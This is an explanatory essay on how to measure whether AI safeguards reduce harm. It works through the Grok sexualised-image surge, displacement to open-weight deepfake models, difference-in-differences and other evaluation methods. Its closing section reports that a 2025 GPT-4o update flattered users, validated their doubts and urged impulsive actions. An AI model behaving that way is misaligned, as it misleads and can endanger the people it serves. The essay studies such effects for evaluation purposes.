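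### How the definition moves the baseline

Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok made at the height of the surge, and one estimate is about two-thirds higher than the other. Conger and colleagues describe both methods, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the detailed figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH).

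| | CCDH | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December–8 January (11 days) | 31 December–8 January (9 days) |
| All images in the period | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, from 1–7 January |
| People who count | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | About 1.8 million |

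The two extra days explain little of the 1.2 million gap because they added only about 200,000 images. Applying CCDH's 65% to the newspaper's 4.4 million images would still give almost 2.9 million sexual images. Most of the gap must come from what each organisation counted and how cautiously it counted. CCDH included images of anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The newspaper used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and it described its estimate as conservative.

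Neither definition is wrong, but a company that measured 65% with CCDH's definition before a restriction and 41% with the newspaper's afterwards could announce a 37% fall although nothing had changed. For Grok, a reader could choose among at least four baselines. The technology site TechSpot reports a calculation by the researcher Genevieve Oh that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. Compared with a later share of 10%, the baselines of 41%, 53%, 65% and 85% give falls of 76%, 81%, 85% and 88%. Only the 53% comes from the organisation that also measured the later share.

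The meaning of a figure can also change when other people repeat it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes the three million images in CCDH's estimate as "explicit", though they include images of people in ordinary swimwear. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH extrapolated that number from 101 sexualised images in its sample that probably showed children. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so "at least" is too strong. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image was also not a legal test for abuse material.

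### Using a trend instead of a single figure

An interrupted time series improves on a simple comparison by measuring the outcome many times at regular intervals. The analyst fits a trend to the measurements from before the restriction and extends it past the starting date, and the extended line serves as the counterfactual. Van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, give the usual regression equation:

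Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome at time t, and T is the time since the restriction began, which is negative beforehand. Xₜ is 0 before the restriction and 1 after it, and εₜ is the variation around the fitted lines. β₀ is the level the old trend reaches when the restriction begins, and β₁ is that trend's slope. β₂ is the immediate jump in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. The estimated effect at any later time T is β₂ + β₃T.

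Suppose the share of revealing images had been rising by 1 percentage point a day and had reached 50%. A restriction then immediately cuts the share by 20 points, and it falls by 2 points a day afterwards. The coefficients are β₀ = 50, β₁ = 1, β₂ = −20 and β₃ = −3. Five days after the restriction, the share is 20%, but it would have been 55% on the old trend, so the effect is −35 points. An analyst who ignored the trend and compared 20% with 50% would estimate the effect at −30 points.

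Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, apply the method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Their data covered 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems, with between 600 and 1,100 cases a month. Admissions fell by about 11% when the ban started, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 16% after they adjusted for the seasons and for extra variation in the counts. They advise researchers to decide in advance whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or a delayed effect. A researcher who tries every shape and keeps the one that fits best is more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

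Estimating both slopes takes at least two observations on each side of the restriction, but two straight lines will pass exactly through any four such points, so estimating the error takes more. Van Leeuwen and colleagues list earlier researchers' rules of thumb, which recommend at least six, eight or twelve observations both before and after. Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no fixed number because the number needed depends on the size of the effect and how much the data vary. They also warn that a longer history can make the projection worse if the trend changed during that period.

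Studying more people does not make up for having few points in time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues used the mathematics scores of more than 42,000 Dutch pupils, each with about eight test results, to estimate the effect of two school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their simplest model, the pace of learning fell by 7.3 points after the first closure. When they added a separate jump in scores at the second closure, the estimated fall shrank to 1.5 points. When they instead allowed for learning to slow as children get older, the estimate changed to a rise of 24.8 points. Only one round of tests took place between the two closures, so the data could hardly separate their effects.

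The published Grok data are even sparser, with one share from before the restrictions and one from after, so they cannot show whether the share was already rising or falling. Daily figures would help but would need careful handling, because the trend changed sharply on 31 December. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post, about 35,000 a day, and then averaged 490,000 a day for the next nine. A straight line through those two averages would predict about 940,000 images on 13 January. Almost any later figure would fall below that forecast and make the restrictions look successful.

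### Restrictions that begin at a peak

Companies and governments often impose restrictions when harm is at a peak, and some of it would have died down anyway. Statisticians call this pull back towards the average regression to the mean. If weekly harm varies around a stable average μ, and the correlation between one week and the next is ρ, then under standard assumptions the expected figure in the week after a value of y is

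E[Y₂ | Y₁ = y] = μ + ρ(y − μ)

Suppose a product averages 100 incidents a week, and the correlation between one week's count and the next is 0.4. After a week with 160 incidents, the company introduces a restriction that has no effect. The expected count for the following week is 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 124, more than a fifth lower. If the company acts only after weeks like that one, restrictions that have no effect will usually appear to work.

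Before-and-after comparisons of job training have the same problem in reverse, as with the women in LaLonde's study, because people often enrol when their earnings have just fallen. Economists call this fall Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s.

A longer history shows what was normal before the dip or the peak, but it can't show whether earnings or usage would have returned to normal on their own. A worker whose trade has disappeared may never earn as much again, and a feature that millions of people have just discovered may stay popular.

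The surge in Grok's images looks like a craze. Requests rose sharply after one post by Musk, and X's head of product said that four days in early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Suppose that the restrictions left 5,700 revealing images a day, as in the case above with a paywall and a technical block. If the craze would otherwise have continued at full strength, the restrictions prevented about 254,000 revealing images a day, or 98%. If use would have returned to its level before 31 December anyway, Grok would have made about 18,000 revealing images a day without the restrictions (again assuming a share of 53%), so they prevented about 13,000 a day, or 69%. The restrictions help in both cases, but the number of images prevented differs by a factor of 20.

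Regression to the mean explains a fall in the number of images better than it explains the fall in the share. The first sample ended on 1 January, only two days into the surge, so the share may not have peaked by then. But a craze for bikini pictures also changes what people ask for, so the share would tend to fall as the craze passed.

### What hourly records would settle

Outsiders can count Grok's public images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh's 24-hour analysis found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. X's internal records could show far more, including the requests that Grok refused. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, describes an investigation whose outcome was still undecided.

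Investigators could use hourly totals of requests, refusals and images to tell whether Grok made fewer images because of a block or because people lost interest. A loss of interest reduces the number of requests, usually over days, whereas the proportion of requests that Grok fulfills falls within minutes when engineers switch on a block. If that proportion dropped sharply at the hour when X's deployment records show a change, and at no other hour, the block would be by far the best explanation.

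The paywall and the technical measures began about four days apart. Daily data would give only four observations between them, but hourly data would give nearly 100. The hourly observations would carry less information than the same number of independent measurements, because one hour resembles the next and nights differ from days. The analysis would have to account for both patterns.

To account for the change in users, investigators could follow only the accounts that were already paying before 9 January. If revealing images fell from half of those accounts' output to a tenth, the paywall could not be the reason. They could also leave Indonesian and Malaysian accounts out of both periods. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adding a control outcome that the intervention should not affect. For Grok, this could be the number of text questions the same accounts asked. A similar fall in text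 questions would suggest that people were losing interest in Grok altogether.

Even complete records would allow a much better estimate of the immediate effect than of the lasting one. Measuring a sudden change at a known hour requires projecting the earlier trend only a short way forward, but an estimate for February depends on how many people would still have wanted these pictures by then. Records from the public account would also not show whether someone who was refused on X then opened Grok's own app.

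## Did the harm fall, or did it move elsewhere?

If Grok refuses a request on X, the user can open Grok's own app, try another company's image generator or ask a stranger to make the picture. If one of these works, the victim is no better off, even though the records of Grok's public account show an improvement. Criminologists call it displacement when harm moves to another product, place or method after one route closes. People can also adapt without leaving a product, for example by rewording a request or opening a new account.

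### How displacement distorts a comparison

Suppose products A and B each account for 1,000 cases of harm a year and would continue to do so if nothing changed. The company behind A then adds a safeguard. Annual cases from A fall by 400, but 200 of those move to B.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, with the new safeguard | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| Product B, unchanged | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 |
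| Both products | 2,000 | 1,800 | −200 |

Suppose a safeguard on system A reduces harmful cases there by 400, but 200 of those cases move to system B, which lacks the safeguard. The safeguard has prevented 200 cases. An analyst who looks only at A will report a fall of 400. One who uses B as a comparison group will report a fall of 600, because A's cases fell by 400 while B's rose by 200. A comparison group normally improves an estimate, but here it makes the estimate worse because the safeguard also affected B.

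The safeguard on A also changed the harm on B, which statisticians call interference. The usual notation rules this out by writing harm on B as Y_B(d_B), where d_B is 1 if B has the safeguard and 0 if it does not. With displacement, harm on B also depends on whether A has the safeguard, so it becomes Y_B(d_A, d_B). The analyst needs to know Y_B(0, 0), which is 1,000, but can observe only Y_B(1, 0), which is 1,200.

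More generally, suppose that F cases disappear from A and a share m of them moves to B:

true net fall = F × (1 − m)

fall estimated with B as the comparison = F × (1 + m)

As more of the harm moves elsewhere, the safeguard prevents less of it, but its estimated effect grows. If all 400 cases moved to B, the comparison would show a reduction of 800 cases even though the safeguard had prevented none.

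Adding more comparison products helps with only part of this problem. If the 200 cases spread evenly over ten products, each would gain 20, and the estimated fall would be 420. That is close to the true effect of 400 on A, but still more than twice the effect on total harm.

### Models that no company can withdraw

How much harm moves elsewhere depends partly on what alternatives people have. Open-weight models remain available whatever any one company does, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counts almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Each copy can produce any number of images, and its owner can keep it on a private computer.

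Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted on the "Adult Requests" board of the anonymous forum 4chan in about six weeks of early 2026. The open Stable Diffusion family accounted for just over 42% of the images, and Wan, an open video model, for 66.5% of the videos. People may turn to this board because mainstream products have refused them, so these shares show where displaced requests can go, but not how many go there.

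Running a model at home takes some skill and equipment. One version of Wan needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which Cui and colleagues say is out of reach for many users. But people who post a request on the board need no equipment, because a small group of producers makes pictures for everyone else, and the most prolific of them made 780. A safeguard at a large company could therefore stop many casual users while hardly affecting those who know where to request pictures.

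### Three forums after a deepfake site closed

In spring 2025, two events gave researchers a chance to look for displacement. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. About a week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider cut it off. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that many members of a Reddit deepfake forum had moved to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the forum in 2018.

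*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) follows three sites that stayed open: 4chan and two it calls Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. The study covers 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. It treats the House vote and the closure as a single event and estimates how many deepfake posts each site would have had without that event.

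Their method, synthetic control, combines several imperfect comparisons into a better one. No other section of a pornography forum grows and shrinks exactly as the deepfake section does, but a weighted average of several sections might. The researchers first choose a donor pool of sections that the event should not have affected, in this case those for other kinds of pornography on the same site. They then give each donor section j a weight wⱼ. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In the simplest version, the researchers choose the weights that minimise

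Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

where Y₁ₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, Yⱼₜ is the number in donor section j, and the outer sum covers only the weeks before the event. Finally, they apply the same weights to the donors' posts after the event. The estimated effect in each later week is Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, the gap between the real section and the synthetic one.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic:

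| Posts | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake section | 100 | 110 | 120 | 190 |
| Donor section X | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Donor section Y | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Synthetic control (half X, half Y) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

Equal weights reproduce the deepfake section exactly in the first three weeks. The estimated effect in week 4 is 190 − 130 = 60 posts. A simple comparison with week 3 would have given 70.

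To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeat the analysis on each donor section, as if the event had affected that section instead. For every section, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio among N sections, the p-value is 1/N. Only ten sections on 4chan were suitable, so the lowest possible p-value there is 0.10.

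| Site and section | Outcome | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
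| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Some of these gaps are large. Website A's deepfake section averaged about 1,570 posts a week over the whole study, so a gap of 737 is nearly half its usual activity. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved deepfake activity between sites rather than suppressing it.

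The timing on Website A does not fit this explanation well. Posts there began to pull away from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, but they could hardly have known that a service provider would cut off MrDeepfakes. A deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell on 16 March. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the event's start to that date, the average gap hardly changed, but the ratio behind the p-value rose from 79 to 635, so the break fits March much better than late April. People arriving from MrDeepfakes did not start the growth, though they may have added to it later.

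Progress in AI could also have produced the gap. The donor sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so if image generators became better or cheaper that spring, deepfake posts would have outgrown the synthetic control even without a new law or closure. A section for AI-made pictures of invented people would be a better donor, because the same progress would affect it too.

The section that grew on Website B covers anything made with AI tools, whether or not it shows a real person. The "Fakes" section, for pictures altered to look like someone else, is closer to the harm, and it showed no clear change. Users may also have started to label the same pictures differently. An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so every section was still recovering when the comparison period began. The extra posts there still probably reflect demand for deepfakes, since 86.1% of a sample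 of 1,000 opening posts asked for them.

The study can also estimate only the combined effect of the vote and the closure, which may have worked in opposite directions. The law could have deterred some users of the remaining sites while the closure sent new users to those sites. The result therefore does not rule out that the law deterred some people.

Total activity rose only if the remaining sites gained more than MrDeepfakes lost, and nobody measured that loss week by week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro see "clear net growth" because each of the three sites had more activity during the study than MrDeepfakes had in its seven-year life. But a site can be larger than MrDeepfakes without having grown.

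MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The weekly gaps on Website A and in Website B's "AI-generated" section add up to 840 posts. If MrDeepfakes was still getting about 134 posts a week when it closed, the growth elsewhere was about six times the loss. But the site may have been much busier by then, and it specialised in videos, whereas a post on another site may hold a single picture. The study gives good reason to doubt that the two events greatly reduced deepfake posting, but it does not establish that they increased it.

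### Age checks for pornography

State laws requiring pornography sites to check users' ages provide a cleaner test, because they took effect on many different dates. Louisiana's was the first, in January 2023. Pornhub complied in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, a rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that had passed laws with a synthetic control built from states that had not. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

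These results are unlikely to come from coincidence or a convenient choice of method. Searches for Pornhub fell in state after state as each law took effect. The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers registered their predictions in advance and that 3,200 estimates from different versions of the analysis agreed with them.

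Even so, the figures cannot show how much viewing moved and how much stopped. Google reports searches for each term relative to that term's own peak, so the two percentages have different bases. If Pornhub had 100 million monthly visits in these states and XVideos had 50 million, the changes would mean a net loss of about 27 million visits, but if XVideos had 150 million, a net gain of about 21 million. Lang and colleagues think that total consumption probably fell, but searches for the general term "porn" rose by 4.3%.

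VPNs also cause interference. A person in Texas who uses one to appear to be in California may be counted there, which lowers the figures for a state with a law and raises them for one without. Counts of VPN searches may also understate the switch to VPNs, because one search can lead to months of use. More than half of the three-month rise in VPN searches came in the first month.

The laws are meant to protect children, but Google's figures do not separate users by age. The whole 51% fall could have come from adults, so even a perfect record of where people went would not show whether fewer children saw pornography.

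### When the substitute is more dangerous

OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, was easy to abuse because users could crush a pill and take a 12-hour dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that deaths from opioids other than heroin, which had been rising fast, levelled off. Heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change and quadrupled within four years. Deaths from heroin and other opioids combined did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each death from other opioids that the change prevented. An evaluator who counted only prescription opioid deaths would have wrongly concluded that the new pill had succeeded.

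The number of people misusing opioids probably did fall. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with about 0.5% of heroin users. If a share s of painkiller users switches to heroin and everyone else stops, the number of deaths stays the same when

s × 0.5% = 0.15%, so s = 30%

On these averages, a measure could lead 70% of users to give up opioids and still save no lives. The same problem would arise if a filter drove a minority of fraudsters from a monitored chatbot to an unrestricted model that helped them deceive more people.

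The strength of substitution varied by state. In states with heavy oxycodone use but relatively little heroin, combined deaths fell, which suggests that the new pill could save lives where users had no easy alternative.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, used death records up to 2017 to compare states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rarer. The states with more misuse later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and in overdose deaths overall. Powell and Pacula attribute this to the growth of the illegal market that former OxyContin users turned to. Their estimate assumes that no other change after 2010 raised overdose deaths more in those states than in the others. If they are right, a study that stopped after three years would have found no net effect from a change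 that eventually caused many deaths.

### When closing a route saved lives

British homes once used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. From 1958, suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were increasing in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

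These figures put a rough limit on displacement. In 1963, about 2,290 people died by gas and 3,430 by other means. By 1975, nearly all of the 3,693 suicides were by other means, an increase of about 260. Even if all of those extra deaths were substitutes for gas, they replaced only about 12% of the gas deaths. The true share could be higher if suicides by other means would otherwise have fallen, which is possible because barbiturate sedatives, often involved in overdoses, were also becoming harder to obtain.

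*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) strengthened the case that making gas less toxic reduced gas suicides. They fell in every age and sex group as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell, which better psychiatric care could not easily explain. But Kreitman also found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups.

Other countries that made their gas safer had less encouraging results. The rates in the table come from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) and cover periods of roughly 8 to 13 years.

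| Place | Gas suicides as a share of all suicides beforehand | Change in gas suicides | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 46% | −95% | −10% |
| England and Wales | 43% | −85% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 21% | −97% | +31% |
| West Germany | 12% | −97% | +12% |
| Belgium | 4% | −87% | +34% |

The increases in total suicides do not prove that people switched methods. In Belgium, gas suicides fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 people while other suicides rose by about 5.9, so most of that rise must have had another cause. Scotland is harder to interpret because other suicides rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell, which could reflect a great deal of displacement or an unrelated rise. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that the rise in Scotland and the Netherlands coincided with the change in the gas but was not caused by it.

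Wider evidence suggests that displacement is usually incomplete. Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries and found that restricting a poison reduced suicides by that poison without an equivalent increase in other methods. After Sri Lanka banned several pesticides between 2008 and 2011, pesticide suicides fell by 51% in four years and all suicides by 21%, while suicides by other methods hardly changed. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* explains that the effect of a restriction on total deaths depends on how lethal the restricted method is, how lethal the alternative is and how determined the person is.

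Safer gas saved lives in England and Wales while the new OxyContin did not, partly because many suicide attempts are impulsive, whereas addiction persists. A person who cannot attempt suicide at once may survive the crisis, but people with an addiction keep looking for another drug. Misuse of AI probably includes both impulsive and persistent behaviour. Someone who asked Grok to undress a stranger because it took only a one-line reply may not bother to find another tool, but a fraudster who makes a living from deception almost certainly will.

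### Outcomes that cover every route

Suicide researchers have standard ways to check for displacement. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined suicides by the restricted method, by other methods, at nearby sites and overall. They found, for example, that doors between railway platforms and tracks reduced deaths at the stations that had them, with no sign of a shift to other stations, though few studies had examined this. An evaluation of an AI safeguard needs to measure similar outcomes, including harm regardless of which tool contributed to it.

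| Outcome | Who could collect it | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| People who have found sexual images of themselves made without consent | National statistics agencies, through surveys of adults and schoolchildren | Victims who never learn that the images exist |
| Money lost to fraud | Banks and payment companies | Losses that nobody notices |
| Deepfakes on public websites | Hotlines and academic researchers | Images that people keep or share privately |
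| Overdoses, self-harm and suicides | Hospitals and death registries | Any role that AI played |
| Movement of refused users between products | AI companies pooling records under a regulator, or researchers with a panel of volunteers | Models that people run on their own computers |

Several of these need organisations that see different parts of the problem to cooperate. Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology that support AI-made intimate images, including search engines, app stores and payment processors, and urge researchers to study how action against one affects the others.

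Counting the harm from every route keeps researchers from mistaking displacement for success. But the total, like a national count of suicides, can be so large that they can't detect how much harm one safeguard prevented.

An evaluator can get a more precise answer by measuring the fall on A and then estimating the share that moved. If researchers follow a random sample of 1,000 people whom A refused and find that half got what they wanted elsewhere, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If A lost 400 cases, then between about 190 and 210 of them did not move. This assumes that each person causes the same amount of harm before and after moving, which the OxyContin figures show can be badly wrong. It also requires people to reveal what they did next. Those with the most to hide are the least likely to answer a survey or join a panel, and if they use an open-weight model at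 home, no company will have a record of it, so their victims may be the only people able to report the harm.

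## What can be learned when a safeguard reaches some users before others?

X restricted Grok's public account for everyone within a few days, so evaluators could compare the account's pictures only with its earlier ones. When a safeguard reaches some users first, the users still waiting for it show how harm was changing anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in harm among users still waiting from the change among users who have the safeguard. The same method badly overstated the gain for the women in LaLonde's study.

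Suppose a company launches a safeguard in half of its markets.

| Harmful outcomes per 100,000 users | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the safeguard arrived | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Where it had not arrived | 38 | 34 | −4 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −8 |

Harm fell from 40 to 28 in the markets where the safeguard launched, and by 4 in the markets where it did not. If harm would have fallen by 4 in both without the safeguard, it would have reached 36 in the launch markets. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 8, or 22% (8 out of 36). A company that looked only at its launch markets would announce a 30% reduction (12 out of 40).

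Chance also affects the estimate of −8. With a million users in each group, its margin of error is about 7, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

### The parallel-trends assumption

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the two assumptions behind this calculation. The main one is parallel trends. If D = 1 marks the group that gets the safeguard and Yₜ(0) is harm in period t without it, then

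E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D=1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D=0]

One assumption is that average harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had got the safeguard. The groups can start at different levels, because subtraction removes any fixed gap. The other assumption is that nobody reacts to the safeguard before it arrives. If users hear that some images will soon be forbidden and rush to make them, the "before" figure is too high and the safeguard looks more effective than it is.

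Parallel trends can fail even when both groups contain the same kinds of people and neither group's mix changes. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, point out that the assumption breaks down if a hidden trait's effect on the outcome changes over time. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of the other are lonely, and that loneliness causes 50 harmful outcomes per 100,000 lonely users in October but 100 in December. Harm then rises by 15 per 100,000 users in the first group and by 10 in the second. If the first group got a safeguard in November that had no effect, the analyst would conclude that it had caused 5 extra cases per 100,000 users.

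The estimated effect can also depend on whether the analyst assumes that, without the safeguard, both groups would have fallen by the same number of cases or by the same percentage. In the example above, the choice hardly matters because both groups started near 40. But suppose the comparison group had started at 10 and fallen to 6. An equal fall in cases would again put the first group at 36 without the safeguard, for an effect of −8. An equal percentage fall, of 40%, would put it at 24, so the actual figure of 28 would mean that the safeguard had increased harm. Starting levels this different are likely because companies tend to aim safeguards at their riskiest users.

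Analysts probe the assumption with an event study, which estimates a separate gap for every period before and after the launch:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖ · 1[t − Gᵢ = k] + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is a fixed level for each user or region i, λₜ is a shock common to everyone in period t, and Gᵢ is the period in which i gets the safeguard. The sum leaves out k = −1, the last period before launch, so each βₖ measures how much the gap between the groups differs from its size in that period. The plotted coefficients should be near zero before launch and move away from zero afterwards.

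A flat line before the launch does not rule out an existing difference in trends. Suppose harm in the launch markets was already falling by 2 cases a month faster than elsewhere. Four months before the launch, the gap would differ from its final pre-launch value by only 6. With a million users in each group, each coefficient has a margin of error of nearly 8, so the drift would probably not reach significance. It would still account for 2 of the 8 cases in the first month, and by the third month it would have produced a fall of 6 even if the safeguard had no effect. Roth and colleagues add that publishing only studies that pass a test for pre-launch trends can itself introduce bias.

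One recommended check is to ask how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the conclusion. If the gap between the groups never changed by more than 3 cases from one month to the next before the launch, an analyst might allow for a departure of up to 3 cases afterwards. The estimate of −8 then becomes a range from −11 to −5, without yet accounting for chance.

### When the launch has many dates

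A rollout often reaches different places at different times, which ought to help, since a coincidence is less likely to follow the safeguard from place to place. For years, researchers analysed such data with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is 1 once the safeguard has reached region i, and β is meant to be the safeguard's average effect. With only two groups and two periods, β equals the −8 in the first table, but it can have the wrong sign when rollout dates are staggered. In the next example, harm would have stayed at 40 everywhere without the safeguard, which takes a month to reach its full effect.

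| Harmful outcomes per 100,000 users | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, safeguard from month 2 | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Region B, safeguard from month 3 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

The safeguard lowers harm by 4 and then by 20 in Region A, and by 4 in Region B, so the average reduction is 9.3. But the regression gives β = +4, which wrongly implies that the safeguard increased harm.

The regression gives +4 because it takes a weighted average of simple comparisons between two regions and two periods, as *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) explains. From month 1 to month 2, harm falls by 4 in A and stays level in B, which correctly gives −4. From month 2 to month 3, the regression uses A as the comparison group for B, although A already has the safeguard. Harm falls by 4 in B and by 16 in A, so this comparison gives +12. The average of −4 and +12 is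 +4. Economists call the second comparison "forbidden" because it subtracts A's growing benefit from the estimated benefit in B.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, expresses the same problem as negative weights. In this example, the weights on the three true effects are 1, −½ and ½:

1 × (−4) + (−½) × (−20) + ½ × (−4) = +4

Newer estimators avoid these weights. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's estimator compares each region only with regions that do not yet have the safeguard, then averages the results using weights that cannot be negative. Kirill Borusyak and others developed one that fits a model to data from before the safeguard reached each region, predicts what would have happened without it, and averages the differences between those predictions and the actual outcomes.

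The newer methods need a region without the safeguard for comparison. In month 3, both regions have it, so these methods can estimate only the effect of −4 in A in month 2. If a third region never got the safeguard and stayed at 40, the newer methods would recover all three effects and their average of −9.3. With the same data, the old regression would give −4 because it would put no weight on the largest effect.

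How often this matters varies by field. Hull used AI agents to reanalyse 1,430 published estimates from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method reversed the sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, but much of that was noise. Only 2.8% to 3.9% of comparisons had both a sign change and a significant difference between the two estimates. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise for business journals, whose subjects include new features on digital platforms. The sign changed in 18.0% to 25.1% of those comparisons, and 7.2% to 10.2% had both a sign change and a significant difference.

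Proserpio's sample is small enough that a single paper can change some of the results. But the disagreements were concentrated in circumstances that AI companies would recognise, namely data where units come and go, as accounts do, and rollouts that eventually reached everyone.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a staggered study of AI use. A Chinese medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send its internal chatbot at least 200 queries a month, then lowered the quota to 100. Headquarters announced the change in an ambiguous memo. Nineteen branches adopted it at once, others waited, and 15 kept the old quota for the rest of the year. Lowering the quota cut queries by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

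The study concerns a quota, not a safeguard, but its methods would also work for safeguards. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query, so they could tell which kind of use had fallen, and they had sales records from outside the chatbot. They also confirmed that the change had reached each branch by checking employees' monthly totals, which stopped clustering at 200 and began to cluster at 100. The main weakness is that local managers chose when to make the change. Branches that act quickly on a memo may be better run, and their sales might have been growing faster anyway, though the trends before the change were flat.

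### Refusal training arrives in a bundle

A company can switch on a filter in one country without changing the rest of the product, but refusal training is part of the model, so it reaches users along with everything else that is new in that version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers usually test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one updated model. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory and fresher data, among other adjustments. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have produced a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

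Difference-in-differences can estimate the effect of a release, but not how much of that effect came from refusal training. Even knowing what each change does by itself would not be enough to work out refusal training's share if changes interact, as they apparently did in April 2025.

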